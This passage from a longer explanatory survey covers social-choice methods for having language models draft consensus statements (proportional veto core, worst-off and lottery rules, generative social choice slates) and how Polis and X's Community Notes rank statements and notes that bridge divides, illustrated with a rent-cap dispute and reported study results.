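| Second | Cap plus repair fund | Cap linked to inflation | Cap linked to inflation |
| Third | Cap linked to inflation | Cap plus repair fund | Cap plus repair fund |
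| Last | No cap | No cap | Strict cap |

With three people and four statements, one person can block a statement if they prefer the other three to it. Two people can block it if they both prefer the same two others, and all three can block it if they all prefer the same one. Olga can therefore block the strict cap alone, although it is the first choice of Maya and Noah and would win under the Schulze method. Maya and Noah can each block having no cap. No person or group can block the two moderate caps, the inflation link and the repair fund, so these make up the core. Noah and Olga both prefer the inflation link to the repair fund, for example, but two people need two such statements to block it.

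Olga's veto lets her block the statement she likes least, but she opposes any cap, and both remaining statements include one.

### Finding a statement that nobody can block

A language model can write an endless number of statements, so nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues' procedure works with a sample:

1. Draw many statements at random from the language model.
2. Pick a member at random and ask which of the remaining statements he or she likes least.
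3. Delete that statement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

If Maya, Noah and Olga each get one turn, they always end with one of the two moderate caps, and which one depends on the order. If Maya goes before Noah, she deletes "no cap", Noah then deletes the repair fund, and the inflation link survives. If Noah goes before Maya, the repair fund survives.

The last remaining statement, the winner, is in the core of the sample because it was available at every turn, and each member deleted a statement they liked less. So no member of a coalition deletes a statement that the whole coalition prefers to the winner. A large coalition gets many turns and uses them all on other statements, leaving too few preferred ones for it to block the winner.

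A sample can misrepresent the full range of statements and members, so the guarantee for the whole population needs some slack, ε. A coalition can then block a statement only if |T|/n + μ(S) is greater than 1 + ε. For any ε above zero, at least a share ε of all possible statements is unblockable. If each of the n members in turn strikes out the (1 − ε)/n of the statements that they like least, a share ε remains, and by the same reasoning as before, no coalition can block what remains. Without slack, the core can be empty, for instance if there is an endless series of statements and everyone prefers each one to the one before.

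The procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of statements drawn is

(8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ))].

For ε = 0.1 and a 5 percent risk of failure, that is about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions to members, whether the group has a hundred members or millions. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid growth of that order. Drafting a good statement is much easier than recognizing one. Under the same assumptions, 30 random drafts would almost certainly include an unblockable statement, but nobody would know which one.

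Slack can also leave small groups unprotected. Since μ(S) can't be more than 1, a coalition with 10 percent of the members or fewer can't block anything when ε is 0.1. In a town of a hundred, eight landlords would have no protection, though twelve would have some.

### Who decides what the possible statements are

The protection depends on the mix of statements the language model produces. Suppose it insulted landlords in 60 drafts out of 100. The sixty tenants could then block every neutral draft (0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20), while the landlords could no longer block the insults (0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80). Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that members have to find the mix broadly acceptable. They suggest using a base model, one not yet trained to be an assistant, because such models seem more politically moderate. Another option is to pick a random member for each draft and have the model write from that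 person's point of view.

In the rent dispute, the second option would produce about 60 drafts for a cap and 40 against. If the tenants prefer every draft for the cap to every draft against it, they can block all 40 drafts against it. The landlords can't keep out the cap, but if they agree on which versions are worst, they can block 39 of the 60 drafts for it, because they prefer more than 60 other drafts to each of those. The joint statement will therefore support a cap, in one of the 21 versions that the landlords mind least. This gives the landlords real influence, and a council might well want to know which cap they would find most bearable. But the headline "Residents back rent cap" would still be wrong about 40 of the residents.

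### Simulated votes on six political topics

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on simulated people. For each of six topics, including abortion, healthcare and policing, a language model (GPT-5 mini) played 100 fictional Americans with detailed biographies. It wrote one statement from each person's point of view, then ranked all 100 statements as each person would. The voting rules used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers scored each winner by its critical ε, the smallest amount of slack that would put it in the core for all 100 people. Zero is the best score, and the insult to landlords would score 0.39.

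| Rule | Abortion | Average of the other five topics |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always picks from the sample's core | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Borda count (points for each rank) | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Schulze method | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Instant runoff | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| A random statement | 0.061 | 0.009 |

The core rule did almost perfectly with 20 statements, so the worst-case figure of 10,800 is very pessimistic. Plurality did worse than picking at random, probably because a statement can be the most common first choice while many other people hate it.

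The Schulze method's scores average 0.011, which is about ten times the core rule's average but still tiny. A typical winner was at most barely past the point at which some coalition could block it. These simulations included nothing like the insult, so they provide little evidence of how the method behaves when a draft is offensive to a minority. On most topics even a random statement scored about 0.01, which suggests that the simulated voters shared few strong objections except to some of the statements on abortion.

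A language model can also write a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. On the general population, this worked about as well as the better voting rules. When the researchers kept only conservative voters, however, a model given only the topic wrote abortion statements with an average critical ε of 0.28, worse than a random statement from the group (0.18). Giving the model descriptions of 20 of the voters reduced this to 0.11, compared with 0.001 for the core rule. The researchers attribute this to training, which they say makes language models reflect the general population. If they are right, a council in a town with unusual opinions has reason to check a model's statement with residents before relying on it.

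### Writing for the least satisfied member

The veto core selects among finished drafts. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to make the writing process fair. A token is a word or part of a word, and a Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decisions made one after another. In their system, each member has a copy of a language model that is given the member's opinion. At each step in writing the joint statement, each copy estimates how likely its member would be to continue with each possible next token, and the system uses these estimates as a measure of approval.

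Their example has two people who disagree about energy. The first wants solar power, and the second wants nuclear. The statement begins "We should" and can continue in three ways. "Invest in clean energy" scores 0.7 with both people, "go nuclear" scores 0.2 with the first and 0.6 with the second, and "wait and see" scores 0.1 with both. After "invest in clean energy", the statement can continue "with a diverse portfolio" (0.8 with the first and 0.9 with the second) or "prioritizing solar" (0.7 and 0.2). The numbers are only illustrative, since real probabilities for one person's next words couldn't add up to more than 1. Multiplying the scores along a path gives each person's score for the full statement.

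| We should … | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Blair and Larson's rule for a single statement is to choose the one whose lowest score is highest,

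X* = the statement X that maximizes minᵢ Uᵢ(X),

where Uᵢ(X) is member i's score. That gives the diverse portfolio. This is an easy case, because the portfolio is the best statement for both people and nearly any sensible rule would choose it.

The rule offers less protection if the model doesn't generate the portfolio statement. It then selects "We should go nuclear", because that statement's lowest score, 0.20, is the highest among the remaining options. Although the rule is meant to protect the solar supporter, he would have to sign the opposite of what he wrote.

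Blair and Larson's other method is a lottery over statements. It sets the probabilities to maximize the product of the members' expected scores. Without the portfolio, the lottery selects "prioritizing solar" with a probability of about 31 percent and "go nuclear" with about 69 percent, which gives the solar supporter an expected score of 0.29 and the nuclear supporter 0.46.

A lottery of this kind is in what economists call the ex-ante core, which means that no coalition could do better with its fair share of the probability. With two people, each has a share of one half. If the solar supporter put all of his half on his favorite statement, he would get 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, less than the 0.29 the lottery gives him. If the system chose "go nuclear" outright, he would get 0.20, and he could object that his half share would give him more.

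A lottery is a fair way to decide which side loses, but one side still loses, because the council receives a single statement that supports either solar or nuclear power. Lotteries make more sense for a series of decisions, such as which group's proposal to discuss first each week, than for one text that is supposed to speak for everybody.

The right lottery is also hard to find in practice, because finding it requires a list of every possible statement. Even two choices at each of 50 steps produce about a million billion statements. Blair and Larson suggest choosing several tokens at a time to shorten the list, but they prove that this can remove the statements everyone would have liked, with no limit on the loss. They checked the lottery on a toy problem with 81 statements. To produce a single statement, they use approximate searches, which have no guarantee.

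### The comparison with the Habermas Machine

Blair and Larson compared their searches with the Habermas Machine on three questions from its original experiments. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the least satisfied member, where lower is better. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model here was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, prompted to write in line with that member's opinion. A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, the model predicted each token only as well as if it had been choosing among three equally likely ones.

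| Method | Average perplexity for the least satisfied member |
|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the four best partial statements at each step) | 2.87 |
| Lookahead (checks four tokens ahead) | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine's procedure with the Llama model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The comparison favors the new methods in two ways. Beam search looks directly for statements with low perplexity, so it should win a comparison based on perplexity. A different model wrote the original Habermas Machine statements, which would raise their perplexity under Llama even if every member loved them. Blair and Larson partly acknowledge this. Predictable wording also lowers perplexity, so a bland statement could score very well.

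To test whether perplexity reflects what people think, Blair and Larson compared the model's scores with 42 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. The scores correlated with the ratings, more strongly when the model had read more of a person's opinion, but they describe the correlation as somewhat low even with the full opinion. People in the DeepMind experiments had voted for the old statements, but no group members rated the new ones. For now, Blair and Larson recommend that groups discuss the output rather than treat it as a decision.

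### A slate in which large enough groups get a statement

All these rules have to represent a divided group with a single text. Generative social choice, the method of Fish and colleagues, instead produces a slate of statements, so each person needs only one that fits their views.

Their guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose n people get a slate of k statements, and the process matches each statement to an equal share of them. With a hundred residents and five statements, each statement is matched to twenty residents. The slate fails if at least n/k people all rate the same missing statement at or above some level, and each of them rates their matched statement below that level. If twenty landlords would all rate a statement about rising costs "excellent", the process can't match all twenty to statements they rate lower.

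To build such a slate, the process finds the statement that makes the twentieth most satisfied person as satisfied as possible. It matches that statement to the twenty people who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats this with those who are left. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose twenty people had a valid complaint, and consider the round in which the process set the first of them aside. All twenty were still unmatched when that round began, so the statement they wanted was available and would have satisfied all twenty at the level they wanted. The process chose a statement that satisfied everyone it matched at least that much, including that first person, who therefore has no valid complaint.

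The proof assumes that a language model can perfectly predict how anyone would rate any statement and can always write the best one. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It put 87 percent of pairs of ratings in the right order. It was poor at spotting which people might agree, so the researchers used a clustering program to group them and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group.

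They then tested the process with real people, asking a hundred US residents to write about abortion. The system produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed the view of someone uncomfortable with abortion who would allow it in cases of special hardship. Another hundred people rated how well each statement captured their view.

| | Slate from the full process | Slate from a single GPT-4o prompt |
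|---|---|---|
| Matched statement captures my view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group found with a common complaint | 5 | 9 |

The results are very good, and they come from people rating the statements against their own opinions. But the simple prompt did nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from offering several statements and matching people to them. The average rating across all the statements, matched or not, was 2.74 out of 6, between "moderately" and "well". The researchers also made the matches after seeing the ratings, choosing those that gave the highest average, which inflates the scores of both slates. Neither slate came close to breaking the guarantee, which would take a group of twenty people, but the researchers could look for complaints only among the ten statements people had rated.

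### Sharing out words instead of statements

A fixed number of statements can hide how popular each opinion is. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the slate a word budget instead, and a group with a tenth of the people controls a tenth of the words. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. One short statement for each opinion would represent everyone, but it would look like an even split. Under the new guarantee, the majority's opinion has to fill nine tenths of the space.

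Giving each view space in proportion to its supporters protects readers from false balance, but if nine out of ten people make the same single point, nine tenths of the slate's words must still go to it. A council would learn just as much from a short statement followed by "nine people".

The newer guarantee still holds in a weaker form when the language model makes mistakes. If the model's statements win at least 80 percent of the supporters that the best possible statement would, and it uses the word limit at 90 percent efficiency, a group may have to be up to about 1.4 times as large (1/(0.8 × 0.9)) for the guarantee to protect it. A group that would have needed 20 people could then need 28. If the model's predictions of ratings can be off by one point, members of a protected group may end up two points worse off than the exact guarantee would allow.

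Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each slate used about 160 words to represent 41 to 80 people. GPT-4o, which also wrote the slates, estimated each person's satisfaction from 1 to 6. PROSE's slates averaged 3.4 to 3.9, while the alternatives averaged 2.5 to 3.3. One alternative wrote five statements of any length. Its slates were two to three times as long as PROSE's but scored lower, because five statements left some people with nothing that suited them. For a council, a larger number of short statements may be better than a few thorough ones.

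The guarantee didn't fully hold in these tests. Boehmer and colleagues tried 100 other statements on each topic, and between 5 and 19 percent of them would have given some large enough group a valid complaint, according to GPT-4o's estimates. The researchers did not ask any of the reviewers or residents themselves.

### Middle grounds in logic

Logicians have tried to define common ground without votes or scores. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, consider people who compare pairs of options, such as which of two groups to save from a car accident. A set of statements is a middle ground if it meets five conditions:

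- It is consistent and isn't empty of content.
- If the people don't contradict each other, it amounts to everything they said.
- None of its statements contradicts any single statement by anyone.
- Each of its statements follows from what at least one person said.
- No stronger set meets the other four conditions.

Suppose one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another would choose the opposite. The researchers suggest a middle ground, that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. The first person's choice implies this. The second person may have been thinking of the dogs, so his choice doesn't rule it out.

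He might still disagree if he cares most about adults. The conditions require only that a statement follow from one person's views and not contradict any single remark by the others. In one of George and Ozaki's proofs, this allows a "middle ground" that is just one side's position. Say one person prefers a park to a parking lot and a library to a gym, while another has the opposite preferences. "A park and a library are better than a parking lot and a gym" follows from the first person's views. It contradicts the second person's two preferences together but neither alone, so it meets the conditions, and so does the reverse statement. As in the discursive dilemma, checking claims one at a time misses a conflict with the whole position.

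Their more useful result for councils is that sometimes no middle ground exists, and their algorithm can report that.

### When the best available statement is still a bad one

The veto core compares statements only with each other, so it still returns the draft that survives the deletions even if everyone dislikes every draft. The worst-off rule does use scores, but it selects the draft whose lowest score is highest, however low that score is. A reader who sees "selected by a rule that protects minorities" would probably assume that the minority accepted the result, which neither rule guarantees.

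A council could fix this by asking members to rate the winning statement and publishing it as a joint statement only if everyone at least somewhat agreed. Otherwise, it would report who thinks what. If Olga rated both moderate caps 2 out of 7, the council would report that two residents want a cap and one opposes it, which is more useful than a joint statement that she rejects.

Requiring everyone's agreement would often leave a group without a statement, since fewer than half of the divided groups in Bakker and colleagues' experiment agreed unanimously on one. It would also give each person a veto and a reason to exaggerate, and rankings were meant to prevent that exaggeration. A softer rule could require the agreement of, for example, most tenants and most landlords. But someone would have to define the sides in advance, which would lose the veto core's main advantage of protecting groups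 nobody thought to name.

The council could also include "no joint statement" among the options. For the veto core, it would then have to decide what share of the possible statements this option counts for. If 60 percent of the drafts support the cap and 40 percent oppose it, the tenants can still block "no joint statement" as long as its share is below one third. Above one third, the landlords can block every draft that supports the cap, and no joint statement appears. No choice of share is neutral, because the share expresses how much the council prefers silence to a statement that two fifths of the residents reject. The council should therefore choose the share before it sees the drafts.

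### Simulated people may agree too easily

Apart from the abortion surveys, the results for these rules come from language models standing in for people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested how closely simulated groups resemble real ones. The human groups had discussed a logic puzzle in which players decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao recreated 100 of these discussions, replacing each person with a simulated participant that started from that person's original answer.

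Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51 percent ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85 percent of the time with the model in ordinary chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode. But when Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, 74 percent of all the simulated groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. The simulated participants hardly ever stayed silent, while about a fifth of the people never posted a message.

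Unlike the rent cap question, a logic puzzle has a correct answer that everyone can converge on. In a small additional test, Shao recreated a classroom discussion among 20 people about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the simulated participants were more reluctant to change their opinions than the real ones. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that simulated people always agree too much.

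Chooi and colleagues' simulated voters never talked to each other, so they couldn't persuade each other. But they all came from one language model, which could give them similar tastes despite their different biographies. In Shao's study, the reasoning groups agreed 91 percent of the time even when the participants couldn't see each other's messages, though they may have known the answer to that version of the puzzle. If the simulated voters shared tastes in this way, they would have few strong objections in common, and the Schulze method would look safer than it is. Asking a hundred real residents to rank twenty real drafts would test this directly and cost much less than the DeepMind experiments.

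## Records from platforms that look for agreement across divides

Two platforms in public use collect votes on short texts from far more people than any of the experiments did. On Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, participants vote on each other's statements. On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, users add corrective notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Both platforms favor texts that win support from people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging.

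### How Polis sorts voters into groups

The organizers of a Polis conversation write the first statements. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analyzed 119 conversations and found a median of 23 of these statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to one another, but they can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

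Polis groups people using only their votes, without data on who is a tenant or a landlord. With 128 statements, the median in Gelauff's data, each participant is a point in a space of 128 dimensions, and people who vote alike lie close together. Polis uses principal component analysis to flatten this space into a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the difference between people as possible. It then divides the people on the map into two to five groups, so that they are as close as possible to the center of their own group. Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that some people can still end up far from that center.

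The Polis report lists statements that divide the groups and statements that all of them support. Polis calls the second kind "group-informed consensus". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines it as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside every group. If the hundred residents in the rent dispute used Polis, and it found the tenants and the landlords as two groups, the votes might look like this:

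| Statement | Tenants who agree | Landlords who agree | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents should rise by at most 3 percent a year. | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Landlords should have to fix broken heating within a week. | 95% | 45% | 75% |
| The council should publish what repairs cost in this town. | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Housing matters to this town. | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More people support the heating rule than the published costs, but most landlords reject it, so the published costs rank higher when support is compared across groups. The slogan about housing ranks first by both measures.

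The output includes divisive statements too, so it is closer to a report of opinions than to a joint statement. Organizers can also use it to start a conversation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which Polis found five opinion groups. The paper proposes a discussion format in which moderators invite people from different groups to explain their reasons.

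### What the software and the organizers decide

The groups are less clear-cut than a colored map suggests. Of 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two, the lowest number the software can choose. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous groups. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from scratch using the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. He doesn't consider either result more correct. But a statement that two groups support may no longer count as consensus if the software splits one of them, so the list of consensus statements depends partly on the order in which people voted.

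Chooi and colleagues object that ranking by support across groups protects only the groups a platform has identified, whereas the proportional veto core protects every possible coalition. For example, if eight landlords vote like the tenants on everything except repairs, Polis will probably group them with the tenants, and the ranking will barely reflect their disagreement about repairs.

Polis also decides which statement each person sees next. In its intended design, a statement is more likely to appear if it is new, if it separates the groups and if people have agreed with it. The part for agreement is the square of

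(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2).

After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported gets (11/12)² and one that everyone rejected gets (1/12)². If they are otherwise equal, the first is 121 times as likely to appear. (A software error switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

This could make a town look more united than it is, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason agreement is so common on Polis. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 81.7 percent drew more agreement than disagreement, compared with 80.2 percent among those with at least one such vote. The statements that Polis had barely promoted therefore did almost as well. People may prefer to write things others will like. Either way, "most residents agreed" is an ordinary result on Polis, and a council shouldn't read too much into it.

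The organizers also have a large influence. They rejected about 45 percent of the statements participants submitted, and Polis doesn't tell people what happened to their statement. Some rejections remove duplicates or abuse, but the published data don't include the reasons.

### A town consultation with a million votes

One of the largest Polis conversations took place in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green. From February 14 to March 17, 2025, residents proposed and voted on ideas for the county's next 25 years. The county's report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* lists 3,940 ideas. The average participant therefore cast about 131 votes, covering about 3 percent of the ideas.

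After voting closed, Sensemaker, a Google tool that uses the language model Gemini, sorted and summarized the ideas. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), the result covered 12 topics and 70 subtopics. The published report marks each machine-written summary with an asterisk and warns readers to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions. Readers can also use the report to look up how many people voted on an idea and how many agreed. The county also published the full data.

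Residents could therefore check the text against the votes, but the report describes no step at which they could correct or reject it. They also were not asked to rate the text, as the raters in DeliberationBank were. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says that 83 percent of residents surveyed believed the report would lead to a better plan. This figure comes from a vendor and measures people's hopes for the plan, which a resident could share without finding her own opinion in the report.

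The housing summary in *We Asked. You answered* shows why a check would have been useful. It reports that "statements called for" a wider choice of homes, lower housing costs, "responsible development regulations" and help for homeless people. This wording is careful because it doesn't claim that residents in general want these things. But a builder who wants fewer rules and a neighbor who wants more could both call their position "responsible development regulations", so a reader has to go to the individual ideas to find out whether people disagreed.

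### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes originally used a form of majority rule. A note appeared under a post if at least 84 percent of its ratings were positive, which meant that one political camp could push a note through if enough of its members turned up. In early 2022 the platform switched to a model that *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper named after the program's original name, introduced. For each rater and note, the model predicts a rating between 0 (not helpful) and 1 (helpful):

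predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

μ is a general baseline. Each viewpoint is a position on a line with zero in the middle. The model infers these positions from the ratings alone, by placing people who rate notes alike on the same side. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The note's helpfulness score is the support that remains after the model accounts for shared viewpoints. To appear, a note must score at least 0.40 and pass some further checks.

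Suppose 90 left-leaning people and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and right-leaning raters −1, and the baseline plus leniency is 0.2 for everybody. All the left-leaning raters and none of the others find Note A helpful. If h is the note's helpfulness and v its viewpoint, the model needs

0.2 + h + v = 1 for the left, and 0.2 + h − v = 0 for the right.

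Adding the two equations gives h = 0.3, so v = 0.5. For Note B, which 70 percent of each side finds helpful, both equations equal 0.7, so h = 0.5 and v = 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 70% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.3 | 0.5 |
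| Appears under the old majority rule | yes | no |
| Appears under the bridging rule | no | yes |

The ten right-leaning raters have as much influence on the score as the other ninety. The real model estimates all the numbers together and adds a small penalty for large values. This penalty is five times as large for helpfulness as for viewpoints, so the model tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint when possible.

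### Most notes never appear

The most recent figure comes from *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which reports that in data from June 2026, X had published 10.85 percent of the 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings. Earlier counts are similar, though they used different bases. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that 8.3 percent of all notes from January 2021 to January 2025 reached "helpful" status and 87.7 percent remained undecided. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024. A published note can also lose that status when new ratings come in, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

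A note's chances depend heavily on its subject. Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort about a fifth of the notes into ten topics, including these:

| Topic | Notes | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
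| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found the same pattern around four national elections. In the weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9 percent of notes about the election appeared, compared with 14.7 percent of all notes. The gaps were smaller in Britain, France and Germany, at about three to four percentage points.

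Some of these differences may be unrelated to political camps. A fake giveaway is easier to expose than a misleading claim about immigration, and many notes get too few ratings. For example, 7.76 percent of notes in Greek were published, but Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that 11.68 percent would have been if they had received as many ratings as other notes.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) traces the rumor to a data feed that updated some candidates a minute before the others. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. Users proposed 60 notes on 29 of these posts, and 51 of the notes corrected the claim.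 None of these corrections appeared, although most had plenty of ratings. The requirement for agreement across divides also blocked eight notes that defended the rumor.

Opponents of a rent cap have a right to withhold their support from a text that endorses one. But the number of votes in a count is a fact, and in this case the bridging rule let one side keep the correction off the page by refusing to accept that number.

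### Disagreements that don't fit on one line

The score also depends on which divides the model can represent. X's model puts everybody on a single line, which matched the main political divide in all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second line, the model's predictions of ratings outside its training data became about 6 percent more accurate. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

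They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little division over institutions, and 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of the notes in the second group may just be less helpful, since their helpfulness scores were low with either one line or two. But the single-line model can't represent that people at one end of the second line liked them. A platform that wanted to bridge both divides would have to decide whether a note needs support across both or only one, and requiring both would leave even more posts without a note.

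### Notes written or combined by language models

A combined note might win enough support when no single note does. Researchers have built a system in which a language model writes one new note from several proposed for the same post. This could help if one note has the best source, another the clearest wording and a third the missing fact. But raters who each accept some of the combined note's claims may not accept all of them together, which is also a problem with point-by-point aggregation. Combining notes wouldn't obviously have helped in Los Angeles, where 51 notes already made the same correction and some raters wouldn't accept the correction itself.

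Language models already write notes on X. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 27 enrolled AI accounts, whose notes go through the same human ratings as everyone else's. Readers can therefore stop a machine-written text, a power the residents of Warren County didn't have. That check was needed in Los Angeles, where the first draft from X's own tool confirmed that the viral screenshot was real but didn't identify the claim as false. The draft never appeared, and the tool later corrected it.

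### Who is missing from the records

Everyone in these records chose to take part. About one in ten Bowling Green residents did, and because the platform stored no demographic data, nobody can check whether they resembled the other residents. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a national version with about 2,500 people, whom the organizers instead chose at random from every congressional district.

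These platforms can also leave out people who take part only a little. Polis normally excludes anyone with fewer than seven votes from its groups. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and most participants never had a second. Community Notes ignores raters with fewer than ten ratings, and neither platform captures the views of people who read without voting or rating. At the other extreme, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 1 percent of the people allowed to write notes had written 31 percent of them.

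The records also can't show what the same people would have said under another system. The closest comparison is between the periods before and after the rules changed in 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the change with the seven months after. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps after the change, even though a larger share of their relationships was negative (39 percent, up from 32). Polarization also fell among people who were active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain the drop, but other changes on the platform might. Outside judges, ten per note, found the later notes somewhat more helpful on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

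Gelauff mentions one randomized trial involving Polis, by Venkat in 2024, with a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by the one from Polis. A trial like this can show whether people would have preferred a different account of their opinions, which even a million votes can't show.

### Bland text or no text

Polis ranks whatever statements it has, even when none has support from every side, so the top statement is sometimes as empty as "Housing matters to this town". But statements with support from every side can also be specific. One of the shared concerns in the Bowling Green report was traffic on Scottsville Road, which is specific enough to be useful to a planner. The risk is that a council acts on the roads and assumes the shared list covers everything people discussed.

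Community Notes publishes a note only if it reaches a minimum score. Bertani and colleagues describe this as trading coverage for broader agreement. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox* argues that the features that lead people across the political spectrum to trust the system also limit it on polarizing subjects. Low and colleagues found a related tradeoff in Habermolt's joint statements. When language models judged different ways of writing the statements, none came first both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to act on.

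Someone who sees a post on X without a note can't tell whether nobody wrote one, too few people rated it or the raters were split. Polis shows disagreement more clearly because its report includes divisive statements. Neither platform asks people whether a summary of their disagreement is accurate, but a council could. If residents rated "Sixty tenants support the cap and forty landlords oppose it" for accuracy instead of agreement, a bridging rule could select it even though they disagree about the cap.
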